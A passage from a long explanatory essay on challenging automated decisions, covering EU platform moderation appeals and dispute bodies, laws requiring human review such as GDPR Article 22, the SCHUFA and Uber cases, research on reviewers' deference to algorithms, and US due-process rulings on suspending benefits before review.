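The Commission has published figures for both moderation decisions and appeals at Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, for only one period. According to El Español's *Bruselas acusa a Meta y Tiktok de vulnerar la Ley de Servicios* (2025), Meta made more than 918 million moderation decisions affecting EU users between April 2024 and October 2025. Users appealed about 68 million of them, or 7.4%, and won 31% of those appeals. The appeal share is lower than in Medicare Advantage, which is unsurprising because much less is usually at stake. Trujillo and colleagues found that the median post on Pinterest was more than a year old when the platform acted on it. Many owners had probably forgotten their posts by then.

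### What the reversals reveal

The calculation used for insurers also applies here. If Meta decided the appeals correctly, at least 21 million of its decisions, or 2.3% of the total, were wrong. The share could be as high as 95% if every unappealed decision was also wrong, but this is implausible because much of what platforms remove is plain spam.

Insurers can often attribute a reversal to paperwork that arrived late, but Meta mostly cannot. The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) includes the complaint that Facebook and Instagram users could not explain why they were appealing or attach evidence. If that is right, Meta reversed 21 million decisions after looking again at the same posts. Some may have been close calls that a second reviewer could decide either way, but in those cases the first decision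 would also have been close to random.

TikTok's reversals cast doubt on the accuracy it reports. The Act requires platforms to publish the precision of their automated moderation, meaning the share of the posts the software acts on that break the rules. TikTok reported 97.6%, which implies that 2.4% of its automated actions were mistakes. Yet it reversed about 7.1 million decisions after complaints, equal to 2.8% of all the own-initiative actions in its report and 4.2% of its statements in the database. Complaints about a small fraction of TikTok's decisions therefore uncovered more mistakes than its reported precision implies for all of them. Complaints about posts left up may explain part of the gap, as may mistakes by human moderators, which the precision figure does not cover. But the figure would also be accurate only if almost everyone with a good case complained.

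YouTube reversed its decision in fewer than one in ten complaints. It also imposed 1.5 million of the 1.65 million suspensions that large platforms reported for people who repeatedly filed "manifestly unfounded" complaints. YouTube may attract more hopeless complaints, which would explain both numbers. It may also be stricter with people who complain, in which case the threat of suspension could discourage some people with good cases from complaining.

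### Rulings by default

Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute body in Dublin, decides whether a platform has followed its own rules. It received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (November 2026). When its staff could review the content, they overturned the platform's decision 74% of the time. But they could review the content in fewer than a third of their decisions, according to a breakdown by The Journal.

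| Outcome, October 2025 to September 2026 | Decisions (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Platform overturned after review of the content | 3,700 |
| Platform upheld after review of the content | 1,300 |
| Default ruling for the user | 10,000 |
| Procedural ruling for the platform | 1,950 |

Like the insurers' 95%, the 74% is not an error rate, because people brought disputes they expected to win and campaign groups sent in batches of posts they had picked out. The rate was 59% in the centre's previous report, but the mix of cases has changed. The centre began to accept disputes about fraud in December 2025, and it found a violation in 86% of about 1,000 cases where platforms had left up suspected scams.

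Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers the year to March 2026, explains the rule behind the default rulings. The centre asks the platform for the disputed content, such as the last post before the platform closed an account. If the platform doesn't send it within 30 days, the centre may rule for the user without deciding whether the platform was right. If the post is still online, the centre can instead view it through the user's link and decide the case on its merits.

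If Instagram does not send the centre the shop owner's last post, she will probably win. Instagram then pays the fee but can leave her account closed. She will have waited about two months, the centre's average at the time, for a ruling that does not tell her whether she broke a rule. The centre hears from frustrated users in this position every week.

Owners of closed accounts fare worst. By March 2026 the centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but could review the content in fewer than 150 of them. Meta had supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. Access to the content has improved a little since. In September 2026 the centre decided nearly 100 suspension cases after receiving the content, up from about 10 in May.

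Platforms give various reasons for sending nothing. Some told the centre that they could not find the post. According to *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*, a YouTube spokesperson said in 2025 that the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed to share users' data. YouTube and the centre later signed a data-sharing agreement, and YouTube sent its first posts. Even so, the centre received two of the more than 850 items it requested from Google, YouTube's owner, in the year to September 2026.

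Platforms lost 85.5% of outside disputes in late 2025, and defaults probably also explain much of that figure. In the year to March 2026, the centre ruled for the user in 88% of its decisions, and four-fifths of those rulings were defaults. Maynard raises two other possible explanations, that only strong cases get that far or that platforms are too lenient when they review their own decisions.

### Whether platforms obey

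The best data on compliance come from User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin that asks platforms what they did after each ruling. *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, some of whom work at User Rights, reports the results for 2025. TikTok ended up handling the content as User Rights thought it should in about 90% of cases, and Meta did so in about 13%.

These figures also count cases in which User Rights agreed with the platform, which then had nothing to change, and cases in which the platform conceded before any ruling, so they are not quite compliance rates. Eder and colleagues report that complainants got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and fewer than 7% at Meta. A Meta user was much more likely to succeed by complaining to Meta, where 31% of appeals worked, than by going on to User Rights. The disputes that reach User Rights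 are probably harder, but most TikTok complainants still succeeded there.

Many complaints succeeded before User Rights ruled on them. It first passes each complaint to the platform, and in 35.8% of completed cases the platform corrected its decision at that point. The share was more than half at one platform and about 2% at another. An outside body that cannot bind a platform can therefore still help people if the platform is willing to review its decision.

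Appeals Centre Europe often does not know whether platforms carry out its rulings, because they do not tell it consistently. TikTok told the centre that it had followed a ruling to restore a Romanian user's content and remove the penalty on the account, and Meta restored a Czech photographer's picture about three months after the photographer complained. The centre also sent platforms more than 1,000 rulings on suspected hate speech reported by three campaign groups, but it knows of only "a handful" that platforms carried out.

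### Whether appeals repair the system

Hughes (2026), the chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, argues in *The DSA's Sleeping Giant is Waking Up* that rulings matter even when platforms ignore them, because together they reveal where moderation fails. For example, a thousand rulings on counterfeits might reveal that Instagram's software mistakes discount sellers for counterfeiters, a pattern that one shop owner's appeal could not show.

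The Act provides ways to address such a pattern. Articles 34 and 35 require the largest platforms to identify and reduce the risks their services create for society, and Article 35 lists carrying out dispute bodies' rulings as one way to reduce them. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, these platforms must assess their risks and undergo an independent audit at least once a year, then publish both reports and explain whether and how they are following the auditor's recommendations. The Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act, so a platform that ignores the pattern in its appeals should eventually have to answer for doing so.

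Eder, who co-founded User Rights, has been more cautious about what appeals can achieve. In 2024 he wrote that individual remedies cannot reach many of the most important parts of moderation, a view close to Douek's. For example, users do not receive a statement of reasons when a recommendation system promotes someone else's lies. The "virtuous loop" Eder proposed relies on platforms, auditors, regulators and campaign groups, and would work even if nobody appealed.

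In their later article, Eder and colleagues suggest that platforms could use rulings to clarify policies, retrain moderators and adjust the thresholds of automated systems. They add that better moderation would save platforms money on dispute fees. With about 15,000 outside disputes in half a year, the saving is probably too small to influence companies of this size.

Neither Hughes nor Eder and colleagues name a policy or a classifier (the software that sorts posts into allowed and forbidden) that a platform changed because of appeals. They say only that such changes are possible. Because they run dispute bodies, they are the people best placed to know of such a change and would have good reason to publicise it. The lack of an example suggests, but does not prove, that no such change has happened.

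The closest thing to a test involves digiQ, a Slovak group and one of the three that reported hate speech. Most of its disputes concerned posts in Slovak that automated filters had missed or that the platforms had not assessed. Appeals Centre Europe ruled against the platform in 84% of the disputes it could review, which suggests that moderation in Slovak works badly. In the spring of 2026 the centre gave this evidence to the Commission and the board of national regulators, which supervise the system, for their report on systemic risks. But when Hughes wrote in June, most of the posts were still online, and he mentioned no platform that had improved its Slovak filters.

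An outsider could check for such an improvement, because platforms must publish the accuracy of their automated moderation for each official EU language. Trujillo and colleagues found that only Facebook and Instagram did this for all 24 languages in the second half of 2025. If later reports show the two platforms' Slovak filters catching a larger share of forbidden posts, the evidence from digiQ may have contributed.

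Default rulings weaken the feedback loop because they contain no assessment of the content. Of the centre's roughly 16,800 decisions in the year to September 2026, only about 5,000 could give a platform any information about its rules or software, and these were spread over several platforms, many policies and most of the EU's languages. A platform that withholds content therefore also keeps evidence of its mistakes out of the risk assessments.

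Internal complaints contain far more information. In six months the large platforms reversed 17.7 million decisions, and engineers could use these examples of mistakes to retrain a classifier. Some platforms probably do this, given the filter changes that Klonick found and the commercial reasons companies have to avoid annoying their users. But a platform can publish all the required reports without linking any fix to appeals. Agence Europe's *Commission identifies massive risks on online platforms* describes an EU report that lists better automated and human moderation among the platforms' measures, but these improvements may or may not have come from appeals.

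Reversal rates also give little sign that platforms are learning from their mistakes. If they were, the rate should tend to fall, but it was 30% over the Act's first two years and 39.1% in late 2025. The two figures cover different sets of services, so they do not show that moderation got worse. The rate could also stay high while moderation improved if people became better at choosing which decisions to appeal.

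In one documented fix, the European Commission forced Meta to change its appeal process. The Commission opened an investigation in April 2024 and made Meta's commitments legally binding on November 30, 2026, according to its *Commission accepts Meta's commitments under the DSA to simplify reporting illegal content*. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that Meta has four months to carry them out. Meta must add a text box in which users can explain their complaint, and let them attach up to three files. A shop owner accused of selling counterfeits, for example, will be able to send her suppliers' invoices. Meta could also use the explanations to find out why its software makes mistakes.

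## What counts as human review in law and in practice

Meta's new text box will let users explain their complaints, but the Digital Services Act requires only loose human supervision of the responses. Other laws define human review more precisely, though they differ on which decisions people can have reviewed and what the reviewer must be able to do.

### Six laws compared

The best-known right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An institution may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person has explicitly consented. When the institution relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest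 the decision.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The EU has also passed the AI Act, which regulates "high-risk" uses such as credit scoring and recruitment, and the Platform Work Directive, which protects people who find work through apps. In the United States, Colorado has SB 26-189, and California's privacy agency has issued rules on automated decision-making technology (ADMT).

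| Law | Decisions covered | What the reviewer must be able to do | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Fully automated, with legal or similarly significant effects | Change the decision after considering all the relevant data (regulators' guidance) | One month, or three for complex requests |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | The same effects, without "meaningful human involvement" | Intervene; the Act gives no further detail | One month, or three for complex requests |
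| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Based on the output of a high-risk system, with a serious adverse effect | Nothing, since the right is only to an explanation | None |
| EU Platform Work Directive | Made or supported by software, such as closing a worker's account | Override the software | Two weeks |
| Colorado SB 26-189 | Adverse, and materially influenced by software | Change the outcome, where review is commercially reasonable | 45 days (proposed) |
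| California ADMT rules | Lending, housing, education, jobs and health care, without real human involvement | Interpret the output, weigh other information and overturn the decision | 45 days, or 90 with an extension |

None of these laws suspends a decision while someone challenges it. Only the Platform Work Directive does much to protect other people in the same position. If a decision has infringed a worker's rights, the platform must take steps to avoid similar decisions in future, which can include changing the software or no longer using it. Member states had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026) described them as still working on it in August.

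The time limits apply no matter how many people ask for a review. If the benefits agency in the earlier example tripled its decisions without hiring more reviewers, the wait for a review would exceed the GDPR's one-month limit after about two weeks.

Under the GDPR, an institution can avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision. To stop institutions from doing this in name only, the EU's privacy regulators issued guidance in 2018 saying that the person must have the authority and competence to change the result. According to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026), the Dutch Data Protection Authority added in a 2025 draft that reviewers must also use this authority when a case calls for it, so an office that never overrules its software would need to explain why.

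The British Act puts a similar test into statute. A decision counts as solely automated unless a person was meaningfully involved, and the institution must consider how far it relied on profiling. The test came into force in February 2026, after HMRC had suspended payments like Ruth's. It would require HMRC to show that its staff had done more than act on the flight match.

In other ways the British law is looser than the European one. *€825m Fine For Uber Shines Spotlight On Automated Decision Making* (2026), by the law firm Mills & Reeve, explains that an institution can now base automated decisions on its own "legitimate interests". The institution has to tell people about the decisions and offer them a way to contest the result and get a human review, so people are protected mostly after the decision has taken effect.

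The AI Act covers more decisions than the GDPR but gives people weaker rights. If a loan officer considers a credit score and then refuses the loan herself, Article 22 of the GDPR may not apply, because a person decided. Article 86 of the AI Act would still entitle the applicant to a clear explanation of the software's role and the main elements of the decision, but not to a second decision. The Act also requires institutions to assign oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Developers must help those people stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on software.

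The EU postponed its rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. National governments confirmed the delay in May, as Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* (2026) reports, and the EU adopted it on June 29, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The right to an explanation depends on the definition of a high-risk system, so it will probably be of little use before December 2027.

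California has the most precise description of a reviewer. The reviewer must know how to interpret the software's output, consider it alongside any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. Consumers can normally opt out of automated decisions in the areas covered, but a business doesn't have to allow this if it offers an appeal to such a reviewer. A separate California bill, SB 947, as introduced in early 2026, would bar employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss a worker.

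Colorado's law covers decisions that software influenced but did not make alone, so a company cannot avoid it by having a manager sign the result. But the law requires human review only where it is commercially reasonable. This could weaken the right to review where volumes are largest, since a company that refuses 100,000 people a month can argue that reviewing every refusal would cost too much.

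### The proposed change to Article 22

The EU may soon loosen Article 22. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed replacing the right in Article 22 with a list of conditions under which institutions may make automated decisions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, welcomed an early draft from the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, for dropping this change.

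In May 2026 the Council of the EU (2026) brought back part of the change. Its new draft kept the right and the safeguards of human intervention and contestation, but would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. A delivery platform could then argue that suspending a courier by software was necessary for its contract with her, and offer a human review only afterwards. At least for decisions under contracts, the right to have a person decide would become a right to appeal to a person.

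National governments approved their negotiating position on October 21, 2026, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026). The European Parliament had not yet adopted its own, so the original Article 22 still applies.

### When a score is itself a decision

SCHUFA, Germany's main credit bureau, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. After receiving a poor score, a bank refused a loan to an applicant known in the court papers as OQ. OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held and how it had used them. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but treated the details as a trade secret, and argued that the banks made the decisions.

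The EU's Court of Justice ruled in OQ's case in December 2023 that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, OQ could not have got a useful explanation from anyone. The bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the calculation because its score would not have been a decision.

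The ruling makes the status of a score depend on how its buyers use it. A lender that refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants whose scores fall below its cut-off plainly draws strongly on the score. Another lender might refuse 600 and approve the rest after looking at their bank statements. The same score may be a decision when the first lender uses it but only evidence when the second does. The Court did not set a refusal rate at which a score becomes a decision, and SCHUFA may not know how each lender uses its scores.

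By the same reasoning, the travel match behind Ruth's suspension would probably count as a decision, since HMRC stopped payments on the strength of it. (British courts no longer have to follow the EU's court.)

Later rulings have continued in this direction. PPC Land reports that Austria's privacy regulator found automated credit-scoring indicators unlawful under Article 22 in September 2025, and that a German court ordered SCHUFA to explain individual scores two months later. In August 2026 a court in Berlin upheld an order against a solar firm that had run automated credit checks on customers before visiting their homes.

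The SCHUFA ruling lets people challenge the company that built the score, which is closer than the bank clerk to the decision to deploy it. But applicants can still challenge only their own scores, not the bank's cut-off.

### The Uber drivers' complaint

The largest penalty under Article 22 concerns drivers who lost access to the Uber app. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software tracked drivers' behavior and their ratings from passengers, and suspended those it flagged for fraud. The grounds included taking needless detours to raise the fare and accepting trips with no intention of completing them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. Low ratings also led to suspension and, if they persisted, to permanent removal.

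An Uber driver in Lyon might take a longer route because the police have closed a bridge. The software would record the extra kilometres but not the closure. She could clear this up in one sentence, but she would lose her income from the app before anyone at Uber asked.

The case began when 171 French Uber drivers went to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human-rights group. The group complained on their behalf to the French privacy regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and added to the complaint in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands, so the Dutch Data Protection Authority took over. It began its investigation in April 2021, according to Taylor Wessing's *Dutch DPA imposes record breaking fine of EUR 290 million*.

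The Dutch authority dealt with the complaint in three parts. It fined Uber €10 million in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers properly about their data, and €290 million in July 2024 for sending their data to the United States. On August 17, 2026, it fined Uber €824,990,000 over the automated deactivations, finding that no human had been involved in the decisions and that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made them.

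The drivers waited about six years from their complaint to a ruling on the deactivations. A driver whom Uber removed in 2018 waited eight years for it. The authority says Uber has stopped the practice, but the period the authority examined ended four years before the fine.

The ruling is not final. Uber has appealed, and it is still contesting the fines from 2023 and 2024. An analysis cited by PPC Land found that courts had annulled, or companies were still challenging, close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far.

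Uber also disputes what happened. It told Sterling that most suspensions for suspected fraud were brief and that it had never left a permanent deactivation to software. It considers the fine disproportionate because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. But that figure excludes everyone its software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total. The number of drivers also matters less than Uber suggests, because regulators calculate such fines from a company's turnover. This fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, a little under half the legal maximum.

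IO+ expects the appeal to test the line between software that flags a case for a person to decide and software whose recommendation a person merely approves. Dutch judges have already considered that line once, after a few drivers whom Uber had dismissed for alleged fraud sued the company in Amsterdam in 2020. The district court accepted Uber's argument that specialist staff had reviewed their cases, but in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic. The drivers got that ruling in about two and a half years, less than half the time the regulator took.

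The fine goes to the Dutch state, so the drivers receive nothing from it. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers seek data about the decisions, is preparing a class action to get them compensation.

Few people can expect a regulator to do as much for them. According to PPC Land, the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. European regulators warned in July 2026 that rising numbers of complaints, some driven by AI, were stretching their staff. Many people never complain. In a Dutch survey, nearly two in five did not know they had a right to human intervention.

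### How reviewers treat software's recommendations

The Dutch authority objected that no person had looked at the drivers' cases. Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, doubts that a person would have helped much. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies from around the world and raised two objections to them.

Green identified two problems with policies that require human oversight. The first is that people cannot do what the policies expect of them. Green cited experiments in which people shown a computer's prediction could not reliably tell when it was wrong, and both followed bad advice and overruled good advice. The second is that human oversight makes a faulty system look acceptable. An agency can buy poor software, assign a clerk to oversee it and blame the clerk when something goes wrong. Green wanted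 agencies to produce evidence that their planned oversight will work before they adopt a system.

Experiments published since then support much of the first objection. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with the help of a simulated AI. Those with no AI or an unbiased one picked candidates of different races equally often. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, in up to 90% of cases. Participants who first took a test of their own unconscious associations were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for the job.

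A little extra work can also make people more deferential to AI. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues gave 2,784 people an annotation task in which an AI suggested the answers. Participants who had to supply a correction whenever they flagged a suggestion as wrong accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag them. People who were sceptical of AI caught the most errors.

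Institutions sometimes make rejecting an automated recommendation more work than accepting it. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained about a British immigration tool indicated that officials had to write an explanation if they rejected its recommendation, but not if they accepted it. An official with many cases can save time on each one by accepting the recommendation.

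From 2014, software in Poland's job centres sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Staff could change the result, but they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group. The reasons they gave included lack of time and fear of their superiors. The low rate alone would not prove that staff were deferring to the software, because the software might have been right, but their reasons suggest that many of them never seriously considered whether it was.

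People may defer to human recommendations as much as to automated ones. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands with more than 2,800 people, including 1,345 civil servants. Participants were no more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. If people defer to recommendations from either source, an appeals reviewer who reads a colleague's refusal first may also be biased. An institution could reduce this bias by having reviewers assess the evidence before they see the original decision.

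Most of these participants were helping to make a first decision, which nobody was contesting. An appeals reviewer hears from someone who says the result is wrong and often sends supporting documents. The Medicare judges showed that reviewers who hold hearings and don't report to anyone in the original office can defer very little to its decisions.

### When a human appeal adds errors

A reviewer who is willing to overrule the software can make decisions less accurate. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argued against a general right to have a person decide. People are biased and inconsistent, often in ways that are harder to detect than a program's faults, so a human appeal from an accurate system can add errors as well as remove them. Huq preferred a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", which courts would enforce by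 examining how well the system performs.

Reviewing appeals reduces the number of errors only if the reviewer overturns more wrong decisions than correct ones. Let p be the share of appealed decisions that are wrong, a the share of those wrong decisions that she overturns, and b the share of correct appealed decisions that she overturns. The condition is then that p × a is greater than (1 − p) × b.

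Suppose a reviewer overturns 80% of the wrong decisions that reach her and 15% of the correct ones. The table shows her results for 1,000 appeals, first when few of the decisions are wrong and then when many are.

| | 10% of appealed decisions wrong | 40% of appealed decisions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 100 | 400 |
| Errors corrected | 80 | 320 |
| New errors | 135 | 90 |
| Errors after review | 155 | 170 |
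| Reversal rate | 21.5% | 41% |

The same reviewer increases the number of errors by more than half in the first case and cuts it by more than half in the second. She corrects as many errors as she introduces when about 16% of the appealed decisions are wrong. So human appeals can improve on software that is right 95% of the time if the people it has treated wrongly are much more likely to appeal than everyone else. If everyone appealed, this reviewer would introduce more errors than she corrected.

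A simple count treats every error as equally bad. In the first case, 80 people receive a benefit they need and 135 receive one they are not entitled to. The appeals are still worth having if wrongly refusing someone does at least 1.7 times as much harm as wrongly paying someone. Most people would probably agree that it does when a family's basic income is at stake, but would not say the same about a licence to fly aircraft.

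Bail decisions in the United States are a good test of Huq's concern because judges often see an algorithm's recommendation and can overrule it. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that about 90% of the judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. The randomised trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) was more favourable to judges. It found that showing a judge the recommendations did not make bail decisions more accurate, but that replacing the judge with the algorithm would have made them less accurate.

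The two studies covered different courts and tools, and the trial tested the judge's decisions as a whole, not only the overrides. They suggest that an institution should measure its own reviewers. It could have an independent panel decide a random sample of the reviewers' cases again, and estimate a and b from the disagreements.

Some of the best evidence for human judgement comes from a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff use a score to help decide which reports to investigate. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to show them some wrong scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they had other grounds for judging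 the risk.

Staff at the same hotline also reduced a racial disparity. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) calculated that following the score alone would have produced a gap of 20 percentage points between the shares of Black and white children whose cases were investigated, compared with 9 points when staff made the decisions. The smaller gap does not show that the staff's decisions were more accurate, because the true risk to each child is unknown.

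The hotline staff had information that the software lacked. An appeal can give a reviewer the same advantage, because the appellant can supply a school letter or explain that the bridge was closed. Huq's objection is much stronger against a reviewer who looks at the same data again and reaches a different view.

### What a reviewer needs

Stewart lists five ways for contestation to fail, including a lack of evidence, of standards and of a remedy. Lack of evidence was the most common obstacle. It was the main one in 126 of the 168 legal cases in the survey, while lack of an explanation was the main one in only 7%. These cases all reached a court or a regulator, so we can infer little from them about people who never learned enough to complain. Still, most of the six laws do more to get people an explanation than to get them evidence.

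After iTutorGroup, an online tutoring company, rejected a job applicant, she sent an otherwise identical application with a more recent date of birth, and the company offered her an interview. The US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission sued, alleging that the company's software automatically rejected older applicants, and iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle the case in 2023.

Stewart proposes a right to run such tests. People could alter a system's inputs and see whether the result changes, without learning how the software works. Ruth, for example, could have entered an invented traveller who flies out of Belfast and drives home from Dublin. If the system had flagged that traveller too, she would have shown that the fault was in the rule, not in her file. Fraudsters could use the same tool to learn what gets past the system, which is presumably one reason Stewart would let only licensed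 representatives run the tests in high-risk areas.

A reviewer also needs a standard for judging when a decision is wrong. If the standard is only whether a driver's rating was below Uber's threshold, she will uphold almost every deactivation. She can consider that a few passengers may have marked him down for his accent if the standard is whether he gave poor service. Most of the six laws let the institution choose the standard. Stewart recommends that institutions publish their standards and follow their own earlier rulings.

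Some challenges cannot succeed under existing law. In six of Stewart's cases, people who sued online platforms obtained full access to evidence about the algorithms but still lost, because Section 230, a US law, shields platforms from liability for much of what their users post.

Even with good evidence and a clear standard, a reviewer may be afraid to use her authority. The Polish staff were formally free to change the software's result. The Platform Work Directive addresses this by protecting reviewers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job, including when they override the software.

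Finally, the reviewer has to be able to order a remedy that repairs the harm. HMRC backdates Ruth's Child Benefit, but reopening a driver's account does not pay him for the weeks he could not work. The Platform Work Directive requires a platform to correct a wrongful decision within two weeks or compensate the worker. The French drivers can also claim compensation under the GDPR, but they have to go to court if Uber refuses to pay.

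## Delaying the effect of a decision until it is reviewed

Sending Ruth her missing Child Benefit later doesn't undo the weeks she had to manage without it. An institution can prevent much of this harm, without reviewing anything faster, by changing when its decisions take effect. If HMRC keeps paying Ruth until someone has read her school letter, her time to correction is zero, and a slow review causes her some worry and paperwork but no loss of income.

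An institution can suspend decisions whenever they are appealed, or warn people and wait for a reply before it acts. It can let software approve applications but never refuse them. It can also rule in the person's favor if the decision-maker misses a deadline.

### A hearing before or after the payments stop

In the late 1960s, New York City could stop a family's welfare payments about a week after warning them by letter. The family could send a written statement to a senior official but could not speak to him, and they got a full hearing only after the payments had stopped. State rules required a decision within 22 working days of a request for that hearing, but officials admitted they did not meet this deadline. Twenty recipients sued, and in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) a majority of the US Supreme Court held that the city had to hear recipients before stopping their payments.

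The majority reasoned that stopping welfare during a dispute may deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Someone who is busy finding food is also less able to fight a bureaucracy, so stopping payments before the review makes a wrong decision harder to correct. The majority accepted that the state would rarely recover what it paid to ineligible people in the meantime, and suggested holding hearings promptly to limit the cost. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it had never owed.

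Six years later the Court reached the opposite result for disability benefits. A state agency had concluded from medical reports that a man named Eldridge was no longer disabled. It sent him its reasons and invited a reply, and it stopped his benefit after he answered in writing. He could have a hearing afterwards, but the whole process would take more than a year. Justice Lewis Powell (1976), writing for the majority in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, held that this procedure was enough. He reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that doctors' reports can settle most of the disputes on paper. The first reason is weaker than it sounds, since a footnote to the opinion gives the median liquid savings of a disabled worker's family in 1965 as $940.

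Powell's opinion is best known for its balancing test. To decide what procedure the government owes someone, a court weighs:

- the private interest that the decision affects
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take it away, and the probable value of extra or different safeguards
- the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that those safeguards would require.

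### The test when the error rate is known

Powell could judge the risk of error only from appeals. Eldridge's supporters pointed out that claimants won 58.6% of their appeals against reconsideration decisions. Powell preferred to count reversals as a share of all denials, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% excluding those the agency corrected at reconsideration, typically within two months. As with the insurers, these shares of all denials are only minimum estimates of the error rate. But claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so some of the reversed decisions may have been reasonable when the agency made them.

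An institution that runs software can find out much more. It can investigate a random sample of the cases that the software flags, or end up investigating nearly all of them, as HMRC did. Let e be the share of adverse decisions that are wrong, L the harm to someone who wrongly goes without until the review, U the money lost by paying an ineligible person until then, and K the extra cost per case of holding the review first. Waiting is worthwhile if

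e × L > (1 − e) × U + K.

Powell used no formula, and courts also weigh things that are hard to value in money. The calculation is still useful for HMRC's checks, where e was 61% and K was close to zero because staff had to read the claimants' evidence anyway. A family with two children, like Ruth's, gets about £180 of Child Benefit every four weeks. For every 100 such families flagged, paying during a four-week check would have cost HMRC about £7,000 for the 39 that were ineligible and spared the 61 eligible families four weeks without the money. This is worth doing if waiting four weeks for £180 does an eligible family at least £115 worth of harm. Among the matched claimants in Northern Ireland, nine in ten of whom were eligible, the threshold would be £20.

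The Northern Irish figure shows a weakness in the test. Powell wrote that procedures should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions", but a national average can hide a group for whom the software is nearly always wrong. An institution that knows its error rates should therefore do the calculation separately for each group it can identify.

The choice of threshold also affects whether waiting is better. In the earlier example of a fraud score, a threshold of 60 flagged 4,900 honest people and 1,800 fraudsters, and a threshold of 80 flagged 980 and 1,200. Leaving K aside, waiting is better at the lower threshold if the harm to each honest person is at least 37% of the money lost on each fraudster. At the higher threshold, the harm must be at least 122% of that loss. An agency that flags more honest people by setting a lower threshold therefore has a weaker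 case for stopping payments before review.

The final question in the test is whether a safeguard would catch the errors, and a hearing is not always the best safeguard. HMRC, for example, could have run its payroll check before suspending anyone, without holding a hearing.

### Notice helps people who never appeal

Suspending a decision during an appeal protects only people who appeal, while advance notice protects everyone who receives it, though only for a fixed time. Thousands of eligible people lost their HMRC payments, but continuing payments during a formal reconsideration would have helped only the 300 or so who asked for one. The month's notice that HMRC introduced in March 2026 lets people collect their documents while their payments continue.

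The right length of notice depends on what evidence people have to find. The Supreme Court thought New York's seven days acceptable in most cases, partly because a caseworker also met the recipient to discuss the doubts about her claim. Seven days would be too short for Ruth, who needs papers from a school, a bank and a doctor. A letter doesn't help someone who has moved house or cannot read it. If HMRC treats that person's silence as proof of emigration, notice only delays the loss of money by a month.

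Advance notice also gives people who are breaking the rules time to act before a decision takes effect. A fraudulent seller who learns that a platform will close her account on Friday can take customers' money before then.

### Medicare's three-day appeal

Medicare gives patients notice and a very quick appeal when their care is about to end. The rules are in *Procedures and Beneficiary Rights for Expedited Determinations and Reconsiderations* (2004), published in eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations. Suppose the woman with the broken hip has traditional Medicare and is recovering in a skilled nursing facility.

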